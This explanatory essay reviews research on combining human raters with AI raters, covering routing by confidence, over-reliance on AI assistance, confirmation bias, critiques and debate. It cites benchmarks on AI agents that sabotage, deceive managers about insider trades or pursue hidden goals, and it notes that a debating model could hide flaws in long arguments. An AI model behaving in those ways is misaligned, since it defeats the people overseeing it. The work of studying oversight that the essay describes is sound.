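Suppose an AI rater judges 100 answers and gets 80 right. A second AI model also gets 80 right but makes 18 of the same 20 mistakes, so it can correct only two of them, and the pair can get at most 82 right. A person gets only 65 right, but those include 8 of the 20 that the first rater got wrong, so the rater and the person together can get up to 88 right. The person is less accurate than the second model but more useful for correcting the first rater, provided that someone can tell when to trust the person over the rater.

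That proviso matters a lot. On yes-or-no questions, a coin flip would be right on roughly 10 of the AI's 20 mistakes, which gives a ceiling of 90, but nobody could tell when to trust it. A large opportunity is therefore weak evidence of skill. Finding a recognizable kind of item on which people win most of their disagreements with the AI is more informative. Because opportunity minus risk equals human accuracy minus AI accuracy, people can win most disagreements only on items they judge more accurately than the AI does.

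The opportunity also depends on how far the two judges' mistakes overlap:

opportunity = human accuracy × AI error rate − covariance of their errors.

The covariance is zero if the two judges' errors are unrelated and positive if both tend to be wrong on the same items, which happens when some items are hard for everyone.

### Lay raters against GPT-5-mini

For *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Yuzheng Xu and colleagues recruited 420 people from an online pool of workers experienced in testing AI models. Three to five people answered each item, and their majority answer counted as the human answer. They could search the web and use AI tools, as long as they didn't rely entirely on AI. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered each item 20 times, and its most common answer counted as the AI answer.

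The researchers began with 1,886 items and dropped a set of simple factual questions because the model got 98.3% of them right. The remaining 1,586 items included graduate-level science, long reading passages, logic puzzles, fact-finding and three sets of transcripts in which an AI system might be deceiving someone.

On the 952 held-out test items, GPT-5-mini was right 68.9% of the time and the human majority 49.9%. The majority was right and the model wrong on 8.9% of items (the opportunity), so choosing the right one every time they disagreed would have raised accuracy to about 78%. The model must have been right and the majority wrong on about 28% (the risk), three times as many. These figures imply a correlation of only about .3 between human and AI errors, but that doesn't help much when people are wrong half the time.

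People were more accurate than the model in only one set, conversations in which an AI tutor might have had a hidden goal. They judged 83.3% of the 60 test conversations correctly and the model judged 81.7% correctly, a difference of one conversation.

### Committees against Claude Sonnet and Gemini

Shi and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the earlier study, focused on tasks that resemble overseeing AI systems. They collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items. Some people had AI help, but the figures here come from those without it. Three unaided people judged each item, and their most common answer counted. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash each answered five times.

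The human committees were right about 62.5% of the items and Sonnet about 65.3%. Only the committees were right on 12.7% of the items (the opportunity), or 37% of those Sonnet got wrong. Only Sonnet was right on 15.5% (the risk). At least one of them was right on 78.0%, which is the ceiling on their combined accuracy. If their errors had been unrelated, the opportunity would have been .625 × .347, or 21.7%, so overlapping mistakes reduced it by 9 points.

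Another AI model would have helped less than the human committees did. On the 3,163 test items, the committees' errors had a correlation of .41 with either model's errors, while the two models' errors had a correlation of .60 with each other. The committees and Gemini were almost equally accurate, at 64.6% and 64.9%, but the committees were right where Sonnet was wrong on 12.1% of all items, compared with only 7.9% for Gemini. Some of the human corrections were probably lucky guesses, since many items had only two possible answers.

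The averages conceal large differences between tasks:

| Task (test items) | People | Sonnet | Opportunity | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should a household robot do this? (511) | 84.7% | 78.3% | 10.0% | 3.5% |
| Finding facts (240) | 80.4% | 81.2% | 10.0% | 10.8% |
| Cultural knowledge (1,227) | 71.0% | 72.8% | 10.9% | 12.7% |
| Sabotage by an AI agent (106) | 60.4% | 68.9% | 16.0% | 24.5% |
| Deceptive messages (371) | 46.9% | 46.6% | 14.8% | 14.6% |
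| Which reply did the user prefer? (412) | 46.1% | 53.4% | 17.0% | 24.3% |
| Reasoning puzzles (238) | 39.9% | 49.2% | 11.3% | 20.6% |
| When to treat groups differently (58) | 37.9% | 84.5% | 6.9% | 53.4% |

The household tasks are the only ones where the committees clearly beat Sonnet. On the questions about groups, which the researchers based on legislation and medical sources, more than half the time people were wrong and Sonnet was right. On deceptive messages and preferred replies, which each have two possible answers, the committees did no better than chance, so the large opportunities on those two tasks are the least convincing in the table.

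### Who wins which disagreements

Shi and colleagues read the disagreements to see what the human corrections had in common. The table shows how many disagreements people won, followed by how many the model won.

| Kind of item | People–Sonnet | People–Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe household tasks | 48–2 | 20–8 |
| Safe household tasks | 1–15 | 13–14 |
| Honest reports by an agent with an insider tip | 31–2 | 21–3 |
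| Deceptive reports by such an agent | 0–4 | 0–4 |
| Nearly identical replies | 42–25 | 38–25 |
| Other pairs of replies | 28–75 | not given |
| Cultural questions, model marks several answers true | 96–23 | 187–37 |
| Cultural questions, model marks one answer true | 20–133 | 12–117 |

The unsafe household tasks come closest to testing whether people can spot exceptions, because a judge has to notice the one thing that makes an ordinary chore dangerous. People seem good at this, presumably because they have experience with household chores. But they may simply have been quicker to refuse. A judge who refuses more often will do better on the unsafe tasks and worse on the safe ones, and this is how people compared with Sonnet. They still beat Sonnet 49 to 17 overall, so the extra caution helped more than it hurt. Sonnet might have done as well if it had been told to be more careful. Against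 Gemini the overall score was 33 to 22, a margin that could easily be due to chance.

Another problem is that only 11 people supplied the unassisted ratings for the household tasks, about 175 each, so one or two unusually cautious people could have affected many of the results. Shi and colleagues also call one answer in the key debatable, namely that a robot should refuse to slice a potato without guidance.

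In the insider-tip cases, an AI agent receives confidential information, makes a trade and reports to its manager, and the judge must decide whether the report is deceptive. An agent can report honestly on a trade that looks bad. In one case, the agent's report mentioned the tip and admitted to having considered it. Three people correctly called the report honest, but both models called it deceptive. The models may have given the misconduct too much weight when the question was only about the report.

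Again, a different threshold could produce the same pattern, because people missed all four of the deceptive reports that the models caught. Many of the cases are probably variations on one scenario, so the 31 wins are weaker evidence than 31 unrelated cases would be. Going by the totals, when people and Sonnet disagreed about deceptive messages outside this scenario, Sonnet was right 48 times and people 24 times, so the 31 wins don't show that people are generally better at recognizing honesty.

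When two replies are nearly identical, the judge has to weigh small differences. In one pair, both replies made the same four points. One ended by asking about a film the user had seen, and the other added a generic introduction and conclusion. The user had preferred the one with the question, and three people agreed, while both models chose the padded reply.

This may show that people judge conversation better, but it could equally show that models favor padded replies. If Sonnet picks the wrong reply in more than half of these pairs, it does worse than chance. The evidence is also weak, because a score of 42 to 25 would arise by chance about one time in twenty, and the researchers found the pattern by searching the data rather than testing a prediction. The raters and the models also didn't see the earlier conversation, which the user had seen. Without it, a question about a film looks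 out of place, so a judge who marks it down hasn't necessarily reasoned badly.

The cultural questions gave four possible answers and had the judge mark each one true or false, which tests whether the judge keeps to one standard for calling something true. The models often marked several answers true, and people usually did better than the models when that happened. But 93% of the questions had exactly one true answer, as anyone used to quizzes would expect, even though the format allowed more. An overseer could probably get much of the same benefit without involving people, by making the model choose its single best answer.

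### Look-ups, manipulation and technical faults

Xu and colleagues found 12 fact-finding questions that people got right and GPT-5-mini got wrong. All 12 needed only one search, such as a question about the oldest film that Catherine Deneuve produced. The model did better when a question required several steps, such as working out who won the presidential election in the year Nancy Pelosi was born.

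A simple look-up is a case of reading one feature at a time, and people with a search engine do it fairly well. But access to search seems to matter far more here than whether the judge is human. In the later study, people found 80.4% of the facts, and Sonnet, which had a search engine, found 81.2%. The small model Qwen3.5-9B, presumably without one, found 7.9%. Xu and colleagues also let participants use AI tools, so another AI model may have supplied some of the 12 human corrections.

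The transcripts of possible deception suggest that people and models focus on different things. In the conversations with the AI tutor, people caught attempts to build trust and draw out personal information, while GPT-5-mini caught technical threats such as suspicious links. Their errors hardly overlapped. In another set of transcripts, an AI agent carried out routine office work and sometimes pursued a harmful side goal. People noticed conduct that resembled everyday fraud, while the model detected departures from the agent's instructions, such as paying the wrong amount.

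This division is plausible because most adults have met a manipulative person, but few will patiently compare fifty actions with a specification. If the division holds up, an overseer could ask people to judge how an AI system treats the person it is talking to and have a model check the system's steps against the specification.

But the tutor set had only 100 conversations, and the model was wrong about fewer than 20 of them, so the human side of the pattern is based on few cases. Another AI model had written most of each honest conversation, so the honest conversations may have been recognizable by their style.

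The answer key for the office transcripts has a more serious flaw. It counts an agent as deceptive only if the agent achieved its side goal, so a judge who notices a failed attempt at sabotage is marked wrong. Shi and colleagues found a transcript where this seems to have happened. Of the 106 transcripts, 71 counted as deceptive, so a judge who called every agent suspicious would have scored 67%. On the test portion in the earlier study, GPT-5-mini scored 57.8% and the human majority 42.2%. The flaw in the key makes the disagreements hard to interpret.

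Shi and colleagues also turned these patterns into written rules for deciding whether a person or an AI model should judge each item. On average, following the rules worked no better than using the AI alone. The patterns may be real but too specific to the items on which Xu and colleagues found them.

### Pictures that are easy for people

The clearest remaining human advantage may be in vision. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer. One question shows a group of coffee mugs, and the model has to count those at the front with no steam rising from them. In another, it has to name the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

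The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The researchers grouped the questions into sets of four close variants. When a model had to answer all four correctly on every repeated try, the average for the five fell to 85.8%. Some of this drop is arithmetic, since a model that is right 97% of the time would get four independent questions all right only 89% of the time. People would sometimes slip under such a strict rule too. But visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less with pictures than with text.

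The selection of questions exaggerates the weakness. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, and if reviewers agreed that it was easy for people and that a failure would look absurd, so the test collects known weak spots. *HumanSightBench* (2026) argues that a test of this kind should establish, independently of how models do, that people can solve the questions. Current models also showed consistent weaknesses on its 2,876 questions, which cover skills such as counting, reading text in images and following moving objects.

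Models often share these weaknesses. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) tested 24 models on 522 tasks that require an intuitive understanding of a scene. On 503 of the tasks, at least five models failed, and typically 80% of the models that failed a given task did so for the same reason. An AI model assigned the reasons from a list of about a dozen, so some of the agreement may arise because the categories are broad.

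Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026), which presents the company's own test, includes a photograph of horses pulling plows, with a question about whether the chains are taking the load. The chains are visibly taut, but GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 all answered on all three attempts that they hang slack. Elorian picked its examples to make a point, but this one does show that models from different developers can all make the same mistake, even when each is asked three times.

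In these cases, the AI rater fails to read a cue. If it misreads a photograph, chart or screenshot, it will give the wrong verdict however well it weighs the evidence. A person can supply the missing fact by glancing at the picture, without judging the whole output, so this takes little of their time.

### Who was judging, and which items they judged

None of these results show how often people catch AI errors in general. Both large studies used lay raters. On graduate-level science questions in the earlier study, the human majority was right 44.3% of the time and GPT-5-mini 68.2%, though chemists would presumably have done much better on the chemistry questions. Experts might therefore catch more of the errors that AI raters make, but they cost more and might make some of the same errors as a model because they share more of its textbook knowledge.

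Instructions and incentives also matter. In the earlier study, a human majority scored 42.2% on the office transcripts, while new raters in the later study scored 60.4% on transcripts from the same source. The earlier figure comes from only 64 transcripts, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the 18-point gap.

The two research teams also chose their tasks in opposite ways. Xu and colleagues looked for tasks on which AI models substantially outperform laypeople, which tends to make the opportunity smaller. Shi and colleagues required a screening model to score below 70%, which tends to make it larger. That was sensible, because combining two judges can't help much if one is nearly perfect. But it excluded tests of hidden flaws in code and of cheating by AI models, where the screening model scored about 96%, so the opportunity can't exceed about 4%. The difference between 8.9% and 12.7%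 is therefore weak evidence about whether people are better at some tasks than others, and neither figure estimates the opportunity in everyday rating work.

Errors in the answer keys add to the uncertainty. When the key to a yes-or-no question is wrong, a human who mistakenly disagrees with a correct AI is scored as right and the AI as wrong. The 90% label accuracy that Shi and colleagues required allows for such errors, so they probably account for some of the 12.7%.

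### Whether the advantage will last

GPT-5-mini, Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash were not the strongest models available by late 2026. The opportunity for people to correct an AI rater can't exceed the rater's error rate, so it has to shrink as models approach perfect accuracy. It could shrink faster than the error rate if models first stop making the mistakes that people find easiest to catch.

Shi and colleagues tested three models against the same unassisted people, which allows a rough check. The table shows the share of each model's errors that the committees got right, with the models ordered by accuracy on each task.

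| Task | Least accurate model | Middle model | Most accurate model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding facts | 80% | 53% | 38% |
| Household tasks | 60% | 46% | 42% |
| Cultural knowledge | 52% | 50% | 40% |

On each of these tasks, people caught a smaller share of the errors when the model was more accurate. Part of the drop on fact-finding arises because the least accurate model apparently had no search engine. On deceptive messages and preferred replies, the share hardly changed between models, but this offers little reassurance because people did no better than chance there. Three models are too few to establish a trend, though we would expect a decline if models stop making the easy mistakes first.

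Human advantages have already disappeared elsewhere. Nine people averaged 83.7% on SimpleBench, a test of more than 200 trick questions and everyday reasoning problems. Its makers used to state on its website that people beat every model tested, including Claude Fable at 81.9%, but they have since crossed that sentence out.

Human review may be worthwhile even when people would correct an AI rater in less than 1% of cases. If the rater judges 100,000 agent actions and is right about 98% of them, it makes 2,000 mistakes. People who catch a third of those would correct nearly 700 errors, a few of which could be serious. For the review to help, they would also have to leave nearly all of the 98,000 correct verdicts alone.

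## Dividing the work between people, AI raters and formulas

People can correct some of an AI rater's mistakes, but overseers benefit only if they know whose verdict to trust on each item. *Routing* uses a rule to choose between the human and AI verdicts for each item. *Rater assistance* shows people something from an AI, such as evidence or a critique, before they give a verdict. Both have worked on at least one task. But assistance can make routing less effective, because routing relies on people making different mistakes from the AI, and assistance can lead them to make the same ones.

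### Routing by the AI's confidence

Routing worked on the fact-checking task that Jain and colleagues studied. Their AI rater, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, split a sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each of 1,918 sentences, discarded the badly formatted runs and took the most common verdict for each sentence. They measured the AI's confidence as the share of the remaining runs that gave that verdict, which ranges from .5 to 1 because there were two possible verdicts.

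Committees of five or six raters judged 80.6% of the sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for single raters and 87.7% for the AI. An appendix gives the committees' figure as 84.7%, still below the AI's. Jain and colleagues then let the committees decide whenever the AI's confidence was .62 or lower. On those 280 sentences, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the committees 71.3%. The rest of the table is calculated from these figures, with counts rounded.

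| Correct verdicts | 280 least confident | Other 1,638 | All 1,918 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 169 (60.5%) | 1,513 (92.4%) | 1,682 (87.7%) |
| Committees alone | 200 (71.3%) | 1,346 (82.2%) | 1,546 (80.6%) |
| Routing | 200 (71.3%) | 1,513 (92.4%) | 1,713 (89.3%) |

The gain from routing is the share of items that go to people, multiplied by how much more accurate people are on those items:

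280/1,918 × (71.3 − 60.5) = 1.6 percentage points.

The committees also found the 280 sentences harder than the others, but routing helped because the AI's accuracy fell much further than theirs. At the raters' usual speed of about 25 ratings an hour, routing also cuts a committee's total work from about 420 hours for the full set to about 60.

Routing also avoids the main danger of overrides, because these committees could not overturn the AI's correct verdicts among the 1,638 sentences where it was already doing well.

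The gain of 1.6 points is probably a little too high, because Jain and colleagues chose the threshold of .62 using results on the same sentences. But they found that a range of thresholds beat the AI alone, so the improvement doesn't depend on choosing exactly .62.

### Showing the evidence or the verdict

Jain and colleagues next tested whether the AI could help people with the sentences it was unsure about. The AI was less accurate than people on those sentences, but a rater can use a good quotation even if the AI drew the wrong conclusion from it. Separate groups of about 70 raters each saw different parts of the AI's work, and another group saw none of it. The table gives the accuracy of single raters on the 280 sentences.

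| What raters saw | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% is an estimate from the other figures in its row. Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts did very well when the AI was right, but they also accepted many of its mistakes, which researchers call *over-reliance*. Showing a verdict and a confidence score without the reasoning also caused over-reliance. Showing quotations helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. It was the only format that raised overall accuracy by a statistically significant amount.

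Raters relied too much on the AI even though the interface warned them in several places that its work could be misleading. Bonuses for accuracy didn't prevent this either. Some raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their ratings right, but those who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still did much worse than unassisted raters when the AI was wrong.

Jain and colleagues formed committees with this kind of help by collecting more ratings from people who saw the search results and quotations. These committees judged 84.5% of the 280 sentences correctly, which raised the combined accuracy to 91.3%. But people who had taken part in earlier rounds could join, so practice may explain some of the improvement. A later round allows a fairer comparison because all its groups came from the same pool of practised raters.

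| Who judged the 280 sentences | Combined accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nobody (AI alone) | 87.7% |
| Early committees, no help | 89.3% |
| Committees with quotations, some raters practised | 91.3% |
| Practised committees, no help | 90.3% |
| Practised committees with quotations | 90.5% |
| Practised committees with quotations, reasoning, verdicts and confidence | 88.9% |

Practised raters did about as well without the quotations as with them. Seeing everything lowered their individual accuracy on the 280 sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. Jain and colleagues call the benefit of combining people and AI "a moving target" for this reason. An overseer who tests assistance on new raters and then leaves it in place may be lowering the same raters' accuracy a few months later.

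### Where routing added little

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* tested routing on a much wider range of tasks. It fitted the thresholds on 40% of the items and tested them on the other 952. Routing raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%, or about four items. Xu and colleagues had planned for about 1,500 items because they expected a gain as large as the one in fact-checking. If the true gain is 0.4 points, a study of this size would detect it about 5% of the time, hardly more often than it would report a gain that didn't exist. The result therefore can't show whether routing helped.

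One problem was that people were 19 points less accurate than the AI, so consulting them could help little. The AI's confidence was also a poor guide to its mistakes. One measure of a confidence signal is how often it is higher for an answer the AI got right than for one it got wrong. A useless signal scores 50% and a perfect one 100%. The best signals scored about 80% across the whole benchmark, but on the transcripts in which an AI system might be deceiving someone, all 39 signals that Xu and colleagues tried scored about 50%. Rescaling the scores can't fix such a signal, because the scores don't separate right answers from wrong ones.

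Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of task, confidence signal, calibration method and human–AI pairing. Even with the best routing rule for each combination, chosen in hindsight, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two judges. This is a demanding comparison, because an overseer would have to know in advance whether people or the AI were better at each task. Across all 3,163 test items, choosing the verdict with more agreement behind it raised accuracy from Claude Sonnet's 67.0% to 67.9%. Choosing correctly every time would have given 79.1%, so the rule achieved less than a tenth of the possible gain.

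Sonnet's confidence was a poor guide to some of the mistakes that people are best at correcting. When Sonnet wrongly approved an unsafe household task, it often gave the same answer all five times. A rule based on agreement kept Sonnet's answer in these cases, which lost 39 human corrections. People also didn't always do better when Sonnet was unsure. When no more than three of its five answers agreed, people were right in 33 disagreements on cultural questions and Sonnet in 17, but on reasoning puzzles people were right in 11 and Sonnet in 17.

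Routing by confidence requires that the AI's confidence be lower when it is likely to be wrong, and that people do better than the AI in those cases. Jain and colleagues met both conditions on a single, fairly uniform task, using dozens of runs per sentence to measure confidence. An overseer can check both conditions on a few hundred items with known answers before relying on the method. If people are better than the AI at a whole type of task, as they were when compared with Sonnet on the household tasks, it may be simpler to send them all of it.

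### Assistance that removes human corrections

Shi and colleagues also tried two kinds of assistance. In one, raters saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a short rationale. The candidates appeared in random order without confidence scores, to discourage raters from just picking the AI's top choice. In the other, Gemini divided the question into subtasks, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the rater.

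| Committee accuracy | No help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate answers, all items | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| Candidate answers, items Sonnet got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Subtasks, all items | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Subtasks, items Gemini got wrong | 36.2% | 21.8% |

The subtasks improved people's overall accuracy, and the candidate answers reduced it only a little. But an overseer who already has the AI's verdicts mainly needs people to correct the AI's errors, and with either kind of assistance people corrected about 40% fewer of them. Sonnet was wrong on 34.7% of the items. People corrected 36.7% of those errors without assistance and 20.6% with it, so the share of all items on which they could correct Sonnet fell from 12.7% to 7.1%. The subtasks made the committees 2 points more accurate but made the best possible combination of their verdicts with Gemini's about 5 points less accurate.

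These comparisons are weaker than those in fact-checking. Shi and colleagues collected each condition in a separate study with different people, and they can't establish that assignment was random. Both assistants also worked without a search engine, although the models they were compared with had one for factual and cultural questions. The lack of search may be why candidate answers lowered accuracy on fact-finding by 26 points.

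Still, the records of what raters saw suggest how the corrections were lost. Raters rarely chose a correct answer that the AI had ranked below a wrong one. On the deceptive messages, those who picked from the list chose the correct alternative only 11% of the time, even though they couldn't see the ranking. A confident rationale for the wrong answer was apparently enough to persuade them.

Gemini was confident about nearly everything, so the subtasks left less for people to do than they should have. On the cultural questions, it filled in 96% of the subtasks and left none blank in 86.5% of sessions, so raters mostly reviewed finished answers. In the pair of nearly identical replies where one ended with a question about a film, Gemini had marked the film reference as irrelevant and the other reply as better overall. All three raters who saw this agreed, as did all three who saw Sonnet's candidates,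 but the three without help correctly chose the reply with the film question.

Dividing a task into subtasks can also leave out the question it was meant to answer. Xu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini break items into subtasks, send the uncertain ones to people and assemble the results. For a conversation in which an AI tutor was trying to get a user to click a malicious link, GPT-5-mini produced ten subtasks about gardening, such as removing weeds and keeping cats away. None of them covered whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. The method gave the wrong final answer on all 17 transcripts of possible deception they tested.

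The same method raised accuracy on fact-finding from 45% to 55%, though on only 20 questions. Finding a politician who took office in the year of some other event, for example, divides naturally into separate searches. But whether someone is being manipulated depends on how the parts of a conversation fit together, so a list of facts about it may leave out what matters.

Xu and colleagues also showed people the AI's two most likely answers on 122 items where it was unsure. Single raters improved from 28.4% to 38.3%, roughly matching the AI's 37.7%. They gained 17.4 points on items the AI got right and 5.3 points on items it got wrong, though the latter gain could be due to chance. Most of the improvement came from accepting correct AI answers, which an overseer could have taken directly from the AI without using human raters.

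### When people expect the AI to be right

Human oversight can also weaken when people know that an AI is usually right, because they may look for reasons to agree with it, a form of *confirmation bias*. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues investigated this in *Confirmation Bias* (2026). Simple oversight had looked promising in an earlier study by Samuel Bowman and colleagues (2022), in which people who chatted with a language model answered difficult questions better than either people or the model alone.

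Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the conversations and found that, on questions of factual knowledge, people who answered correctly had exchanged fewer messages with the model than people who answered incorrectly (4.5 on average, compared with 5.6). People who hadn't consulted the model at all did best. This suggests that many people relied on their own knowledge when they knew the answer and otherwise trusted the model, and that cross-examining the model helped less than it seemed to.

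A person who answers the questions they feel sure about and defers to the model on the rest can do better than either would alone, even without catching any mistakes by examining the model's arguments. This advantage can disappear as the model improves. Suppose the person knows 30% of the answers for certain and the model gets 70% right on any kind of question. Together they get .30 + .70 × .70 = 79% right. If the model improves to 99% and the person is wrong about 5% of the things they think they know, together they get .30 × .95 + .70 × .99 = 97.8% right, which is worse than the model alone.

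*Confirmation bias*, the longer version by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), reports a new experiment in which 192 people answered questions about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language. They knew that the AI was usually right, and it answered 75% of the questions correctly. People were right 55% of the time before talking to the AI and 71% afterwards, but they would have reached 75% by always accepting its answer. Half of them first read AI-written arguments for both possible answers. This made them more accurate when the AI was wrong but more reluctant to follow it in general, and gave no significant advantage overall.

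In the main experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 106 freelancers worked through 48 such questions over several weeks. They read a long answer from GPT-4 to each question and could check it online. Half also received questions from GPT-4 meant to guide their research. The guidance gave no overall advantage, and both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answers after researching them, even when the answers were wrong. Checking an answer therefore doesn't guarantee an independent opinion of it. The models were old and the methods simple, so these results identify problems to test for but don't show that oversight can't work.

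In a 2024 review of 106 experiments, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. The teams tended to beat both when people were more accurate than the AI, but to do worse than the AI alone when it was more accurate. Compared with the better of the two, teams usually did worse at making decisions and better at creating content. The overall loss disappeared in studies from 2022 and 2023, so it may partly reflect older AI systems.

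Many such experiments use what Sawyer called clinical synthesis, which did badly in the older research too. Routing is closer to mechanical synthesis, because a fixed rule determines how much the human verdict counts.

### What critiques and debates ask of the judge

An AI can give the rater a list of possible flaws instead of a verdict. The rater can then check a narrow question, such as whether line 40 of a program fails when the input is empty, rather than a broad one, such as whether the program is good. In a 2022 study of self-critiquing models, William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI found that AI critiques helped people find about 50% more flaws in summaries.

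The rater then has to recognize flaws that the AI has made up. In the study of code critics by McAleese and colleagues, people working with the AI reported fewer invented bugs than the AI did alone. Their critiques were more complete than those people wrote alone, but less complete than the AI's. So people can usefully filter the alleged flaws, especially if they can run the code, but they can't tell from a critique whether it has left something out.

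In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having people judge debates between AI models, hoping that lies would be easier to expose than to defend. Ideally, the debaters would narrow their dispute to one small claim that the judge can check. But a dishonest debater could build an argument so long and complicated that nobody can find the flaw.

Debate has worked best in experiments where the debaters know something the judge doesn't. Julian Michael and colleagues tested this in 2023 with questions about stories the judge wasn't allowed to read in full. The debaters could quote passages, and the interface confirmed that the quotations were real. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates between people, compared with 74% after hearing from a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Akbir Khan and colleagues ran a similar experiment with AI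 debaters and reported in 2024 that human judges were right 88% of the time.

Such an adviser is easy to beat, because someone who always trusted it would be right only half the time. Real AI systems are usually right, and their overseers know it. Recchia and colleagues designed their experiments around this harder case. Judges also gain much less from debate when they can see everything the debaters can.

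More recent results are mixed. In a 2025 study by Salman Rahman and colleagues, people's accuracy in judging disputed claims about COVID-19 was about 10 points higher after a debate than after consulting a single AI adviser. But when Jain and colleagues showed raters one argument for each verdict, accuracy on the sentences the AI was unsure about was 64.9%, no better than without help and significantly worse than with quotations alone. These raters had twice as much text to read as those in any other condition, and may have ignored it. The AI also hadn't been trained to argue both sides. The experiment was a fair test of a simple, one-round debate, but not of the full method.

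A judge in a debate mostly has to read evidence and compare two arguments. People can often do this when the debaters supply confirmed quotations and disagree about something specific, because the task is then narrow. A debate that requires the judge to weigh two long essays by overall impression relies on the kind of judgment people do worst.

### Better questions for human judges

Older research offers some advice about what to ask people for. In a 2019 article on strategic decisions, Daniel Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony recommended breaking a decision into separate assessments, making each one independently and from the facts, and reaching an overall verdict only after all of them are finished. They called this the mediating assessments protocol.

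The idea goes back to interviews that Kahneman redesigned for the Israeli army in the 1950s. Interviewers had been forming general impressions of recruits, which predicted almost nothing. Kahneman had them score six traits one at a time, using factual questions about each recruit's past. The interviewers complained that this turned them into robots, so he also let them close their eyes at the end and give an intuitive score. Both the sum of the six scores and the intuitive score predicted performance much better than the old impressions had.

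This may be why overall verdicts added information in some interview studies and were useless in others. An overall impression formed after careful separate ratings draws on more evidence than one formed at the start, and has had less chance to influence how people read that evidence. The full protocol has been tested much less than the interviews that inspired it. For AI ratings, an overseer could collect the overall score last and use a formula to set its weight.

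Rouba Ibrahim, Song-Hee Kim and Jordan Tong suggest changing the question people are asked. In *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* (2021), they compare asking a person for a complete forecast with asking how much the algorithm should adjust its forecast for information that only the person has. They call this second kind of answer a *private information adjustment*.

The advantage comes from leaving out work that the algorithm already does better. Suppose the true value of an item is

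Y = A + B,

where A is the part that the algorithm can work out from its data and B comes from something only the person knows. A person who gives a full forecast has to estimate both parts, and makes a random error with each:

D = (A + u) + (B + v).

The algorithm already has A and can subtract it, but this leaves B + u + v. If the person reports only an adjustment, the algorithm receives B + v, which excludes u, the error the person would introduce by repeating the algorithm's work.

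Suppose B has a variance of 1, u of 2 and v of 0.5, and the errors are independent of everything else. The best linear use of the full forecast then recovers 1/(1 + 2 + 0.5), or 29%, of the variation in B, while the best linear use of the adjustment recovers 1/(1 + 0.5), or 67%. A person who made no random errors with the public information would do equally well either way. Ibrahim, Kim and Tong found support for these predictions in experiments with students and online workers.

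After scoring the listed criteria, a rater could similarly be asked how many points the score should change because of something the list doesn't cover. The rater needs to know what the formula includes but doesn't need to see its score, which could influence the answer. Unlike an override, an adjustment can be given a weight that the overseer learns from past cases. If raters usually adjust by too much, for example, each point of adjustment can count as a third of a point.

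### A protocol for the ibuprofen reply

The reply to the ibuprofen question illustrates how people, AI raters and formulas could share the work. The protocol below is one reasonable design, but nobody has tested it as a whole.

| Subtask | Who does it | How the results combine |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the criteria | Two physicians, working separately | Merge the lists and keep any danger that only one of them named |
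| Reading each criterion | An AI rater with a search engine; people where it is unsure | Route by confidence, then take the majority of three people |
| Weighting the criteria | The physicians, once for each kind of question | Fixed points |
| Applying one standard | A formula | Points earned divided by points possible |
| Spotting exceptions | Three people and an AI model, each reading the user's message alone | Any one flag sends the case to a pharmacist |

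The physicians settle on the same three criteria (dose limit, bleeding warning and advice to see a doctor) and the same points as in the earlier example. The AI rater then checks the reply against each criterion 50 times. If it judges the 1,200 mg limit to be right in 49 runs and finds that the reply warns of bleeding in 48, those verdicts stand.

The reply also links to a health-service page, which might count as advice to see a doctor. The AI judges that it doesn't in only 29 of the 50 runs, a confidence of .58, so the question goes to three raters. They see the reply, the criterion and any relevant quotations from the linked page, but not the AI's verdict or reasoning. Two of them say the link doesn't count, so the formula gives the reply 81%, as before.

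Meanwhile, three other people have read only the message from the worried son or daughter, without the reply, the criteria or the score, so a reassuring answer can't influence them. Each notes any fact that would change what a good reply has to do. One writes that the father has taken most of a packet since breakfast. One such flag is enough to send the case to a pharmacist, who reads the message and the reply without seeing the score. The pharmacist recognizes a possible overdose that the reply ignored, and a fixed rule sets the score to zero.

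One flag should be enough, because a false alarm at this stage takes up a pharmacist's time but doesn't change a score. Suppose 10 of 1,000 messages contain a hidden emergency, and each of three readers catches 60% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the others. If the readers' mistakes are independent, at least one reader will flag about 9 of the emergencies and about 141 harmless messages. Requiring two flags would cut the false alarms to about 7 but catch only 6 or 7 of the emergencies. In practice, readers will tend to miss the same emergencies, so the three will catch fewer than 9. The AI model's separate reading may help if it misses different ones.

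The three raters who judged the doubtful criterion also say how many points they would add or subtract for anything the criteria leave out. The formula gives these adjustments a weight of zero at first. Once experts have scored a few hundred replies, the overseer can fit a weight and see whether the adjustments predict the experts' scores.

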